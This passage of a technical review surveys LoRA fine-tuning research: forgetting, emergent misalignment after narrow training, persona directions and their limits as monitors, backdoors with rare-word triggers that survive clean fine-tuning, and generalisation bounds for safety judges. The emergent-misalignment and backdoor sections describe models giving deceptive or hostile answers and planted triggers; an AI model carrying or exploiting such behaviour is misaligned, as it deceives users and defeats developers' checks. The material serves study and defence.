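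They also built artificial updates of equal size for about 24 Qwen matrices. An update concentrated in one random direction created an intruder in every matrix at the predicted strength. When the update was spread over 16 random directions, the first intruder appeared only at three times that strength. An update along the strongest base directions never created one, because it only strengthened directions that were already there. An update therefore has to be both concentrated and unlike the individual base directions to produce an intruder.

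### Limiting the update in each matrix

The formula suggests reducing forgetting by lowering $\alpha$ in each matrix so that the adapter finishes training below the threshold. Xie and Alanwar set the target at 70% of the critical strength. Since an adapter's final strength is unknown before training, they estimated it from one earlier run. They left $\alpha$ unchanged where a matrix was already below the target.

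They tested this on Mistral-7B at rank 256, where 91% of the adapted matrices had intruders under the standard settings. The limit reduced the rise in Wikipedia perplexity from 4.71 to 1.77 without lowering accuracy on grade-school mathematics. They compared it with two simpler changes. One used the same reduced $\alpha$ for every matrix, matched to the average of the individual limits. The other halved the learning rate and kept the original $\alpha$. The base model scores 62.6% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

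| Training of the Mistral adapter | Rise in perplexity | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 4.71 | 64.6% | 53.4% |
| Reduced α, individual or uniform | 1.77 with individual limits | 66.0–68.4% | 57.8–58.5% |
| Half the learning rate | 1.12 | 68.8% | 59.0% |

Perplexity was 16% better with individual limits than with the uniform reduction, but the accuracy tests showed no detectable difference between the two. Halving the learning rate reduced forgetting by 76%, more than either method. The benefit therefore came mainly from making the update weaker overall, and the formula is useful in practice for identifying which models need a weaker update. Qwen2.5-7B was mostly below its threshold under the same standard settings, and the limit changed almost nothing. Halving the learning rate reduced its already small rise in perplexity from 0.35 to 0.14.

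### Low rank or training settings

These results bear on a dispute over whether intruders are inherent to LoRA. When Xie and Alanwar changed only the learning rate of the rank-256 Mistral adapter, the share of matrices with an intruder went from none to all:

| Learning rate | Matrices with an intruder |
|---|---|
| 0.000025 | 0% |
| 0.00005 | 3% |
| 0.0001 | 27% |
| 0.0002 | 91% |
| 0.0004 | 93% |
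| 0.0008 | 100% |

At 0.0001, the model was also at least as good at mathematics as at 0.0002, so the extra intruders at 0.0002 brought no benefit. To the objection that their findings depend on the settings, Shuttleworth and colleagues reply that they took theirs from earlier research and the defaults of popular software, and that they also studied models trained by others. This makes intruders typical of LoRA as people use it, but common practice may not show what the method requires. The survey by Lee and colleagues found only one LoRA paper that had tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together.

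The two studies found opposite trends with rank. Shuttleworth and colleagues found fewer intruders at high rank in RoBERTa, while Xie and Alanwar found that the share of matrices with intruders in Mistral rose from 49% at rank 8 to 91% at rank 256. Both used $\alpha = 2r$, but Shuttleworth and colleagues kept the product of $\alpha$ and the learning rate constant, so the learning rate fell from 0.0012 at rank 1 to about 0.00002 at rank 64. Xie and Alanwar used 0.0002 at every rank, which lets a high-rank adapter make larger changes to the weights. The models and tasks also differ, so neither trend isolates the effect of rank.

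The base model also matters. With the same recipe at rank 256, 91% of the matrices in Mistral had intruders, but almost none in OLMo-2-7B did. Low rank still makes intruders much more likely, because it restricts the update to a few directions. Full fine-tuning would need an update 100 to 200 times stronger to reach the same threshold. Whether a LoRA run crosses it depends on the learning rate, $\alpha$, the length of training and the singular values of the base matrix.

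In *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, Sawada and Goyal (2026) question whether unfamiliar directions are the right thing to measure. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on a mixture of mathematics, translation and instructions in Hausa, changing one type of MLP matrix, and measured how much of each fine-tuned matrix's total singular value lay in directions with no close match in the base matrix. The share was 96% after LoRA and 94% after full fine-tuning.

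Their test is much stricter than the original because it requires a similarity of 0.9 and includes all directions instead of the strongest ten. Many base directions have nearly equal singular values, and even a slight update can thoroughly mix such directions while barely changing what the matrix does. The high share after full fine-tuning therefore doesn't contradict the finding that full fine-tuning leaves the strongest directions in place.

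More importantly, Sawada and Goyal found that forgetting can fall while this share stays the same. They added a term to the training objective that favors spreading LoRA's update evenly over its available directions. The entropy effective rank rose from 361 to 888, out of a possible 896. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 19.6 to 14.6, below the 16.6 of full fine-tuning, and the model also fitted the training mixture better. But 97% of the total singular value remained in unmatched directions.

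This is compatible with the threshold formula, since an evenly spread update has no single dominant direction. But just limiting the largest singular value lowered perplexity to 15.7, so it is unclear from these experiments whether the benefit comes from spreading the update evenly or from weakening its strongest direction. TinyLoRA had only 2% of its total singular value in unmatched directions and forgot little, but it fitted the training mixture poorly.

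Changing an adapter's starting point can also reduce forgetting, without changing its rank. In *Least but not Last*, Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026) sorted the base matrix's singular directions from strongest to weakest and started rank-32 adapters from different groups of them. In a model trained to classify photographs, adapters that started from either end of this order caused more forgetting than those that started from the middle, though maximum accuracy on the new task was similar. Even adapters that started from the weakest directions changed the strongest direction more than those that started from the middle.

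## How much behaviour a very small update can change

An update with few trained parameters can change how a model answers questions unrelated to its fine-tuning data. The main example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misaligned more broadly. Betley and colleagues found this effect after training GPT-4o on insecure code, and other researchers have since produced it with rank-1 LoRA, the lowest rank possible.

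### A single rank-1 adapter

Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed in 2025 that one rank-1 adapter is enough to make a model misaligned. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated their set-up, training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 6,000 questions about money paired with risky answers. They asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and counted an answer as misaligned if a second model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment with human values and above 50 for coherence. The share of misaligned answers rose sharply soon after training began.

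A rank-1 adapter on one matrix of this model has fewer than 20,000 trained numbers, while the model has more than 14 billion weights. For an input $x$, it adds

$$\Delta W x = \alpha\, b\,(a^\top x)$$

to the layer's output, where $a$ and $b$ are the trained row and column. Whatever the input, the adapter adds the same vector $b$, and only the amount varies. That leaves no room for separate lessons on how to answer questions about politics, boredom or marriage. The rest of the network must already be able to turn a push along $b$ into hostile answers on all of them.

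A very small update can also be scaled up to strengthen its effect. Rao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 256, so the adapter adds 256 times the trained product to the model's activations (the numbers passed from layer to layer).

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) produces emergent misalignment by adding a vector to a model's activations. In Qwen3.5-27B, a moderate steering strength caused the most misalignment, while a higher strength made the text incoherent.

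Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, looked for such a vector in Qwen2.5 models by subtracting the average activations on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. They call the result a persona direction, following earlier work that attributes emergent misalignment to a "misaligned persona" inside the model. Adding one model's persona direction to another model that shared only its pretraining made 2.8% of the second model's answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing the direction from a model trained on bad medical advice cut its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, so the direction accounts for about half the effect there.

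The direction also existed before the harmful training. The activations of the model that had only been pretrained distinguished a misaligned answer from an aligned one about 89% of the time. But a model can represent this difference without being disposed to give misaligned answers. When Drake and Eberstadt added the direction to the pretrained model, its text mostly became incoherent.

### Rank, full fine-tuning and the choice of data

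Drake and Eberstadt also trained the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model at four LoRA ranks on the insecure code from the original study. The table gives percentages of 800 answers to the eight questions, except in the last column, which gives the rate of insecure code.

| LoRA rank | Misaligned and coherent | Coherent | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 79% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 86% | 3.2% |
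| 32 | 5.1% | 92% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 93% | 5.4% |

The smallest adapter caused the most misalignment and hardly learned to write insecure code. In a separate comparison, 0.3% of answers were misaligned after full fine-tuning and 3.4% after rank-32 LoRA, and the difference held across four random seeds. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that full fine-tuning has room to learn the narrow skill of writing insecure code separately, while a low-rank adapter lacks that capacity, so training it strengthens a broad disposition that makes insecure code more likely.

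Despite this trend, high rank is not a general protection against misalignment, since full fine-tuning on insecure code misaligns GPT-4o. At the same ranks, the 7- and 14-billion-weight models gave at most about 2% misaligned answers. The rank-1 model was also the least coherent, which suggests that its training disturbed it more. A scale and learning rate that suit one rank may not suit another.

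With other data, full fine-tuning is no safer, even on Qwen. Training on bad medical advice led to about 22% misaligned answers in the 32-billion-weight model and 24% in the 7-billion-weight one, while training on good medical advice led to about 1%. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects from health to car maintenance caused more misalignment than training it on insecure code. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

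The harmfulness of the training answers does not predict the rate of misalignment either. Of Drake and Eberstadt's four datasets, advice on extreme sports was rated the most openly harmful, but full fine-tuning on it produced only 6.4% misaligned answers, less than a third of the rate for medical advice. *Position* (2026) reports misalignment from data with no malicious content. Misaligned answers made up 5.9% of a model's coherent answers after training on unusual aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological answers.

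### Why training finds the broad solution

A model could learn to give bad financial advice and otherwise stay the same. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that this narrow solution is harder to learn than a broad one that also changes the model's other behaviour. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes this argument as based on efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if a small update lowers the training loss a lot, and stable if disturbing the weights does not raise the loss much. Gradient descent tends to favour solutions with both properties.

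Zhang and colleagues varied the learning rate schedule in LoRA training on risky financial advice, looking for a solution with less misalignment on other topics. No run had substantially less while fitting the training data equally well. This is weak evidence that no such solution exists, because all the runs used the same kind of training and the same data.

Drake and Eberstadt measured how the training loss changes when the model's activations move along the persona direction. Before training, the slope on insecure code was −0.52, so moving towards the persona made the training answers more probable. A random direction gave a slope of about zero. But the slope along the persona direction was also −0.37 on secure code, which does not cause misalignment, so most of the effect seems to come from something the two datasets share. After full fine-tuning, the slope on insecure code was almost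 zero, as one would expect if the model had learned the skill another way.

Changing the meaning of the training examples can remove the broad effect without changing the adapter's size. Drake and Eberstadt added a statement to the training prompts saying that the user wanted insecure code for a legitimate security exercise. With the same rank-32 adapter, misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to none in 800. Betley and colleagues found a similar result when the code was requested for teaching. When the model was tested without the statement, insecure code also fell from 28% to 10% of its coherent code, so some of the narrow behaviour disappeared too.

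Trying to block the broad solution directly had mixed results. Removing the persona direction from the activations throughout training on insecure code reduced misalignment to 2.0% of coherent prose answers, compared with 5.1% when a random direction was removed. But in a 7-billion-weight model learning bad medical advice, pushing the activations away from the persona direction during training raised the rate from 24% to 50%. This is probably because training compensates for the push, and the compensation remains in the weights when the push stops.

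### Whether the change is sudden

Turner and colleagues reported that a rank-1 adapter changes direction abruptly during training, at about the time the model becomes misaligned. If this held generally, developers could watch a few thousand numbers for a warning. Rao and colleagues tested it by comparing the adapter's vector $v_t$ at step $t$ with its values five steps earlier and later:

$$\cos\big(v_{t-5} - v_t,\; v_{t+5} - v_t\big)$$

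The measure is −1 if the vector keeps moving in a straight line and +1 if it turns back the way it came. It spiked at about step 200, but the spike did not coincide with the change in behaviour. During further training, first on safe advice and then on risky advice again, the measure had many peaks and troughs, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less.

Rao and colleagues also found that an apparent recovery was partly an artefact of answer length. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model almost completely, and further risky advice failed to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again.

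Behaviour can change quickly after a model has learned most of its task. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained rank-32 adapters on insecure code and compared each model with one trained on secure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and showed no significant extra misalignment. Its alignment then deteriorated sharply. Across the seven runs in which the effect appeared, the model had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last safe checkpoint, and at least 75% in every run.

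Stopping training at that checkpoint avoids the effect, if someone has a test that detects it. The last safe step also differs between runs. It was 8 for DeepSeek-V3.1, while for Qwen3-235B it was 24 with one random seed and 12 with another.

Only two of the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, both with more than 200 billion weights, became more misaligned with both seeds. The original eight questions probably exaggerate how common the effect is, because they had been picked for their interesting answers. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance, compared with 20% on the original eight.

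In most of Zhang and colleagues' runs, misalignment rose more gradually as the training loss fell. Some of the apparent suddenness may come from counting only answers that score below a cutoff, since that count can jump when scores slowly cross the cutoff.

### Whether separate runs share a direction

If every misaligned model moved along the same direction, developers could find that direction once and check later models for it. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that directions from models trained on different datasets had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this similarity depends on the format of the data.

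In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77. The similarity between the directions from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, about what unrelated directions would give. Li and colleagues also rewrote the bad medical advice as functions in a computer program, keeping the content the same. In Qwen2.5-32B, the similarity between the directions from the two versions was only 0.46.

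Removing a direction taken from a different model can increase misalignment. When the Olmo model was trained on bad medical advice, 4.5% of its answers were misaligned. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%.

Even the high similarities may overstate the agreement. A model's activations vary much more along some directions than others, so two directions can look similar just because both lean towards those with the most variation. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this by rescaling the activations to vary equally in every direction. The similarity between the directions for financial and extreme-sports advice fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest similarity between any two of their four datasets was 0.27, for insecure code and medical advice. Four runs on the same insecure code with different seeds gave much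 more similar directions, at 0.75 to 0.84.

A monitor built from one run should therefore detect another run of the same model on the same data, and perhaps on data in a similar format. It could easily miss a run on a new kind of data, so a low reading on a known misalignment direction is weak evidence that a model is safe.

Li and colleagues had more success predicting where the misalignment would appear. They averaged the starting model's activations over the training prompts and measured how far each of 822 other prompts lay from that average, which requires no knowledge of the update. After harmful training, prompts closer to the average tended to get more harmful answers, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation somewhat overstates how well the method predicts harmfulness, because they averaged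 prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer that worked best.

The prediction fails for small changes in wording. Adding random tokens to the end of a question did not change its meaning but could change the average harmfulness of the answers by more than 50 points out of 100. Distance from the training prompts barely predicted these changes. A direction fitted to the misaligned model's earlier answers predicted them better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but fitting that direction requires first training and testing the model.

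The overall rate also doesn't show which kinds of misbehaviour to expect. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on 13 datasets and scored them separately on eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with almost the same rate on the original questions could score very differently on these behaviours. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that misalignment also varied widely between questions. Training on wrong career advice left OLMo 3 7B misaligned most often on questions about safety and harm, but also on questions about its worldview and everyday relationships.

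### Implanted behaviour that survives LoRA

A low-rank update can also change too little. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a model to appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, found that fine-tuning on clean data with LoRA mostly leaves a backdoor in place, so developers who download a model may not be able to remove one this way.

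They implanted backdoors in three language models that classify text, using a rare word or a fixed sentence as the trigger, and then fine-tuned the models on clean data. The table gives the share of inputs containing the rare word that still received the attacker's chosen label after fine-tuning. RoRA is their modified version of LoRA.

| Model and task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
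| RoBERTa, film reviews | 13.8% | 99.7% | 6.5% |
| BERT, film reviews | 77.6% | 99.7% | 7.5% |
| LLaMA, film reviews | 33.7% | 100% | 2.3% |
| RoBERTa, grammar | 99.9% | 100% | 5.7% |

On film reviews, models fine-tuned with LoRA classified ordinary inputs about as well as fully fine-tuned models, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. Full fine-tuning does not reliably remove the backdoor either, and on the grammar task it left the backdoor almost intact in all three models.

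Luong and Chen argue that low rank is not the main reason. They analyse a single linear classifier, in which the update can override the backdoor by making the correct label's score outweigh the attacker's. This happens once the update's scale $s$ exceeds

$$s^* = \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{cl}} - \rho_{\text{tr}}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{\text{base}}}{\sigma_\Delta}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{base}}$ and $\sigma_\Delta$ are the largest singular values of the base matrix and the update, and $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ is the strength of the backdoor. $\rho_{\text{cl}}$ measures how much the update supports the correct label, and $\rho_{\text{tr}}$ measures how much the trigger disturbs that support. The formula applies only if $\rho_{\text{cl}}$ is larger than $\rho_{\text{tr}}$. If $\sigma_{\text{base}}$ is 20 times $\sigma_\Delta$, $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ is 0.5 and $\rho_{\text{cl}} - \rho_{\text{tr}}$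 is 0.25, the update has to be 40 times stronger to override the backdoor.

In the trained models, LoRA's updates were far weaker than the base weights. The models could already do most of the clean task, so the adapter had little left to learn. Results from other versions of LoRA also suggest that low rank alone does not explain why backdoors survive LoRA fine-tuning. PiSSA and OLoRA, which initialise the two thin matrices differently, reduced the rare-word backdoor in BERT to 43% and 35% on film reviews, both lower than the result for full fine-tuning. They barely reduced the fixed-sentence backdoor.

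RoRA makes three changes. During training, it randomly switches off part of the base model's contribution, so that the adapter has to learn more of the clean task itself. It also penalises updates that point along the base matrix's singular directions, where the backdoor may lie. After training, it scales up each update until its largest singular value equals that of the base matrix. In RoBERTa, the first change alone cut the rare-word backdoor's success rate from 99.7% to 10.3%. RoRA was less effective against the fixed-sentence backdoor on the grammar task, which still worked on 60% of inputs in BERT and 75% in RoBERTa.

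A strong update that avoids the base model's directions also produces intruder dimensions, which contribute to forgetting. RoRA may therefore remove some useful abilities along with the backdoor. Luong and Chen might not have detected this loss, because they measured only accuracy on the clean task and the success of the attack.

### Steering a robot with 8 to 384 numbers

Small updates can also change physical behaviour. Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, used TinyLoRA to make a simulated robot arm carry objects higher. The arm's controller was a 7-billion-weight model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Tcheng and Zhu trained the model on two tasks that involve moving a bowl, rewarding it for height and penalising it if too many attempts failed. They then tested it on eight other tasks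 in the same scene.

The experiment compared GRPO with an evolutionary search, which tries random changes to the trained parameters and moves towards the changes that work best. The heights in the chart below are averages over the two trained tasks.

| Training | Rise in carry height | Success, trained tasks | Success, eight other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 mm | 99% | 96% |
| GRPO, 8 numbers | about 4 mm | 95% | 64% |
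| GRPO, 256 numbers | 65 mm | 93% | 54% |
| Evolutionary search, 8 numbers | about 5 mm | 97% | 91% |
| Evolutionary search, 256 numbers | 127 mm | 92% | 24% |

The new style carried over to at least one task outside the training set. When the robot put a bowl on a stove, the 256-number update from evolutionary search raised the bowl by 74 mm, and the robot succeeded in 80% of attempts. But with the same update, the robot failed about three-quarters of its attempts across the eight other tasks combined. The training penalty covered only the two trained tasks, so the objective did nothing to preserve performance on the rest.

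Training just eight numbers with GRPO cut success on the other tasks by a third and raised the bowl by only a few millimetres. When Tcheng and Zhu scaled each GRPO update down until success on the other tasks was 90%, the 8-number update raised objects by about 3 mm and the 256-number update by about 36 mm, so the smaller update achieved less for the same effect on other tasks. With only a few random directions available, training may end up using one that disturbs other skills, whereas more directions make it easier to find one that disturbs them less. This resembles the insecure-code result in Qwen, where the rank-1 adapter had the broadest side effects.

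Scaling down an update after training recovered much of the lost ability. At 60% of its full strength, the 256-number GRPO update still raised objects by 32 mm, half its original effect, and success on the other tasks returned to 93%. Developers can find such a setting by testing a few strengths, but they will only know to look for one if they test tasks outside the training set.

GRPO also found more consistent directions than evolutionary search. The average cosine similarity between updates with different numbers of parameters was 0.41 with GRPO and 0.17 with evolutionary search. Each result comes from a single training run in simulation, so it is unclear whether repeated runs with the same settings would agree more closely, or whether a real robot would lose the same skills.

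## What a short update guarantees about average performance

A model's score on its training problems is partly luck, because training selects an update that does well on those particular problems. Some of that success may not carry over to new problems, which is called overfitting. The fewer updates training has to choose from, the less of the score can be due to luck. A short calculation turns this into a generalisation bound, a proved limit on how far performance can fall on new problems of the same kind.

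### Few candidates leave little room for luck

A model that guesses the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions has about a 2.8% chance of getting 60 or more right. Among 1,000 such models, about 28 will reach 60, and the best will look much better than it is. If someone tries only two models, a score of 60 is fairly good evidence of skill.

To make this exact, let $R(h)$ be the average score of an update $h$ over all the problems that might come up, and $\hat R(h)$ its average score on $m$ training problems drawn independently from them. Scores lie between 0 and 1. For a single update, fixed before anyone draws the problems, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard result about averages) limits the chance that the training score is too high by $t$ or more:

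$$\Pr\big[\hat R(h) - R(h) \geq t\big] \leq e^{-2mt^2}$$

If training can produce $N$ different updates, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most $N$ times as large. Setting $N e^{-2mt^2}$ equal to an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives

$$R(h) \geq \hat R(h) - \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, this bound holds for all $N$ updates at once, so it holds for whichever one training picks, regardless of the training method. An update stored in $b$ bits has at most $2^b$ possible values, so $\ln N$ is at most $b \ln 2 \approx 0.69b$. Doubling the number of bits therefore cancels the benefit of doubling the data.

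*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) proves a version of the bound for updates of unequal length. It gives each possible update $h$ its own share $P(h)$ of $\delta$, fixed in advance, which replaces $\ln N$ with $\ln(1/P(h))$. If shorter files get larger shares, the penalty depends on the size of the finished file, even when training could have produced a much longer one. The bound still holds if the shares are a bad guess about which updates will work, but it is weaker.

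The argument counts the possible updates and doesn't require any of them to be simple. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out that a small set of very complicated candidates gets the same guarantee as an equally small set of simple ones. For example, a TinyLoRA update stores only a handful of numbers but can change hundreds of weight matrices at once.

### From intrinsic dimension to a bound

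Aghajanyan and colleagues applied this reasoning to random subspaces. If fine-tuning trains $d$ numbers on $m$ examples, the model's error on new examples exceeds its training error by at most order $\sqrt{d/m}$. This bound doesn't depend on the model's total number of weights, because the base weights and the random map are the same for every possible update.

With the $d_{90}$ values for RoBERTa-Large, $\sqrt{d/m}$ is $\sqrt{207/3{,}700} \approx 0.24$ for MRPC and $\sqrt{774/363{,}000} \approx 0.05$ for QQP. These figures omit constants that make the penalty much larger. The proof in the appendix has $\sqrt{d \log r / m}$, where $r$ is the number of values each stored number can take. With 16 bits per number and 95% confidence, the finite-set formula gives a penalty of 56 percentage points for MRPC and 11 for QQP. Even a perfect training score on MRPC would then guarantee only 44% accuracy,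 which is worse than guessing.

The bound applies only to models trained inside the subspace. Even though RoBERTa-Large has a solution that takes only 207 numbers to describe, the bound gives no guarantee for full fine-tuning, because that update takes hundreds of millions of numbers to describe.

A bound is called vacuous if it guarantees nothing beyond what is trivially true. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave a bound for the pretraining of GPT-2 that was slightly better than vacuous. Combining LoRA with a random subspace guaranteed that the model's first choice of next token would be wrong at most 96.17% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. LoRA alone gave a bound of 100%.

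### A bound for reinforcement learning

RLVR adds a difficulty because the model picks its tokens at random, so it can pass a problem on one try and fail it on another. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) handles this by treating the randomness as a separate input. Sampling a token is equivalent to dividing each token's score by the sampling temperature, adding to each result a random number from a fixed distribution (the Gumbel distribution), and taking the token with the highest total. Since all these random numbers can be drawn before training begins, the answer is a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the update, and the counting argument works as before.

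Their theorem is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every update $h$ satisfies

$$R(h) \;\geq\; \hat R(h) - \Delta\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C(h)\ln 2 + 2\ln C(h) + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The symbols are:

- $R(h)$, the expected reward on a new prompt from the same source as the training prompts
- $\hat R(h)$, the average reward measured on $m$ training prompts with $n$ sampled answers to each
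- $\Delta$, the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, which is 1 for a right-or-wrong check
- $C(h)$, the size of the compressed update in bits
- $\delta$, the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, for example 0.05.

The term $2\ln C(h)$ accounts for recording the file's length. The factor $1 + 1/\sqrt n$ combines the random error from which prompts were drawn with the random error from which answers the model sampled. Sampling more answers per prompt reduces only the error from answers. Reducing the error from prompts requires more prompts or a smaller file.

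As an illustration, take TinyLoRA's 13 numbers at 16 bits each, or 208 bits, and the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. With very many answers per problem and 95% confidence, the penalty is

$$\sqrt{\frac{144.2 + 10.7 + 3.7}{15{,}000}} \approx 0.103$$

or about 10 percentage points. With only four answers per problem it would be 15. A model that scored 91% on the training problems would have a guaranteed average of about 81%. That is above one of the two starting scores that Morris and colleagues give for this model (76%) but below the other (88.2%). Getting the penalty down to one point would take roughly 790,000 problems.

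A rank-1 LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-weight model has about 3 million numbers, or 48 million bits. The same formula gives a penalty of 4,700 points on a 100-point scale, and reducing it to 10 points would take about 1.7 billion problems. In practice such adapters generalise well despite this penalty, and the bound doesn't help explain why.

The guarantee requires the base model to be fixed independently of the training prompts. If Qwen saw the GSM8K training problems during pretraining, as some researchers suspect, its score on them is inflated in a way that the 208 bits don't account for, and the guarantee fails.

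### Training large and storing small

The theorem charges only for the final file, so the training that leads to it can use as many parameters as it likes. Zhu and colleagues take advantage of this in three stages, using Qwen3.5-4B as the base model:

1. They train a teacher by reinforcement learning, with an ordinary rank-64 LoRA adapter.
2. They train a student with TinyLoRA, 16 numbers for each of 249 matrices, or 3,984 in all. The student writes its own answers, and at every token training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. This is on-policy distillation.
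3. They round each of the student's numbers to one of five values and compress the result.

Distillation helps because the teacher gives feedback on every token, while a right-or-wrong reward comes once per answer. Training the small adapter directly by reinforcement learning made the final guarantee 15% lower on average. Compression helps more on programming than on mathematics. Over 80% of the numbers in the programming student round to the same value near zero, so its numbers take an average of 0.83 bits each, compared with 1.91 in the mathematics student.

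The experiments covered four domains. The last column of the table applies the paper's theorem to the reported sizes, with 64 answers per prompt and 95% confidence. It includes 2.2 points to allow for measuring the reward on a random sample of 4,096 prompts instead of all of them.

| Domain | Prompts counted | Size of update | Penalty, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 |
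| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 |

The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy and within 6 to 11 points of the student's. The students kept 84 to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. With ordinary rank-1 LoRA on the same base model, the bound was vacuous no matter how coarsely the researchers rounded the numbers.

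These are substantial guarantees for a model with four billion weights, but a gain over the base model can come from several sources. The base model got only about 5% of the database queries right. Those answers had to follow a strict output format, so learning the format may account for much of the gain, as it did in Gan and Isola's experiments on GSM8K. Some of the prompts may also have been in the pretraining data, since the mathematics problems come from a collection published in 2024 and Qwen3.5 appeared in February 2026.

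### Bounds for safety judges

Supervised training can give useful bounds too, if the task is narrow enough. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) fine-tuned five models that label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. The base models were already safety judges, so the update only had to adapt them to a new set of rules.

Their most compact adapter is a version of TinyLoRA in which all the matrices in a layer share the same few numbers. For Llama Guard 3 8B, one 2-bit number for each of the 32 layers takes up 64 bits. Storing a separate 16-bit scale for each layer would add 512 bits, so they use one scale for the whole model, which brings the total to 80 bits, plus a few for the random seed and other settings.

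The table gives ranges over the five models. The guarantee is an upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence.

| Dataset | Training examples | Test error, ordinary LoRA | Test error, compact adapter | Guaranteed limit, compact adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 9–11% | 14–20% | 36–40% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8–12% | 13–20% | 26–31% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 11–12% | 14–28% | 18–32% |
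| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14–15% | 16–21% | 17–23% |

For ordinary LoRA, the guaranteed limit on error was 100% in every case, even with 300,000 examples. It still had the lower test error throughout, so a developer who chose adapters by their guarantee alone would pick the less accurate judge each time. The comparison slightly favors LoRA because Lamb and colleagues show the LoRA setting that did best on the test.

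Shortening the file further doesn't always improve the guarantee, because coarser rounding also raises the error. Averaged over the models, 2 bits per number gave the best guarantees on the two small datasets and 4 bits on the two large ones. With more data, the size of the file matters less relative to the rounding error.

### Testing on held-out problems instead

The obvious alternative is to set some problems aside, train on the rest and measure the score on the ones the model hasn't seen. Only one update is then under test, so $N = 1$ and the penalty for $k$ held-out problems is

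$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2k}}$$

Setting aside 750 of GSM8K's 7,500 problems for testing gives a penalty of 4.5 points at 95% confidence, less than half the penalty the compression bound gives for the 208-bit update. The held-out penalty doesn't depend on the size of the update, so it is the same for a rank-1 adapter as for full fine-tuning.

The comparison is even less favourable for the reinforcement learning results. Each of the two training stages ran for 200 steps of 64 prompts, so a final student and its teacher together trained on at most 25,600 prompts. The bound uses a sample size of between 439,000 and 2.5 million prompts. The theorem allows this because it doesn't require training to use every prompt, but the great majority were in effect already held out. With a sample size of only 25,600, the penalty in mathematics would be about 36 points before adding anything for the sampling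 of prompts. A plain test on 4,096 unused prompts, with 64 answers to each, would have a penalty of about 2.4 points. It would also work for the teacher, which is the more accurate model.

Lamb and colleagues compared compression bounds directly with held-out tests. Once they set aside about 10% of the examples on the two small datasets, or 1% on Aegis, held-out tests gave the better guarantee. On BeaverTails the two methods stayed within 3 points of each other. Compression bounds were better when the held-out share was very small, by up to 27 points on Egida. They are therefore most useful to someone who has a few hundred labelled examples and can't spare 80 of them. Even that advantage isn't certain, because *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, 2021) found that in artificial classification tasks with very little data, the sharpest held-out bounds still beat bounds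 from PAC-Bayes, the family that includes these compression bounds.

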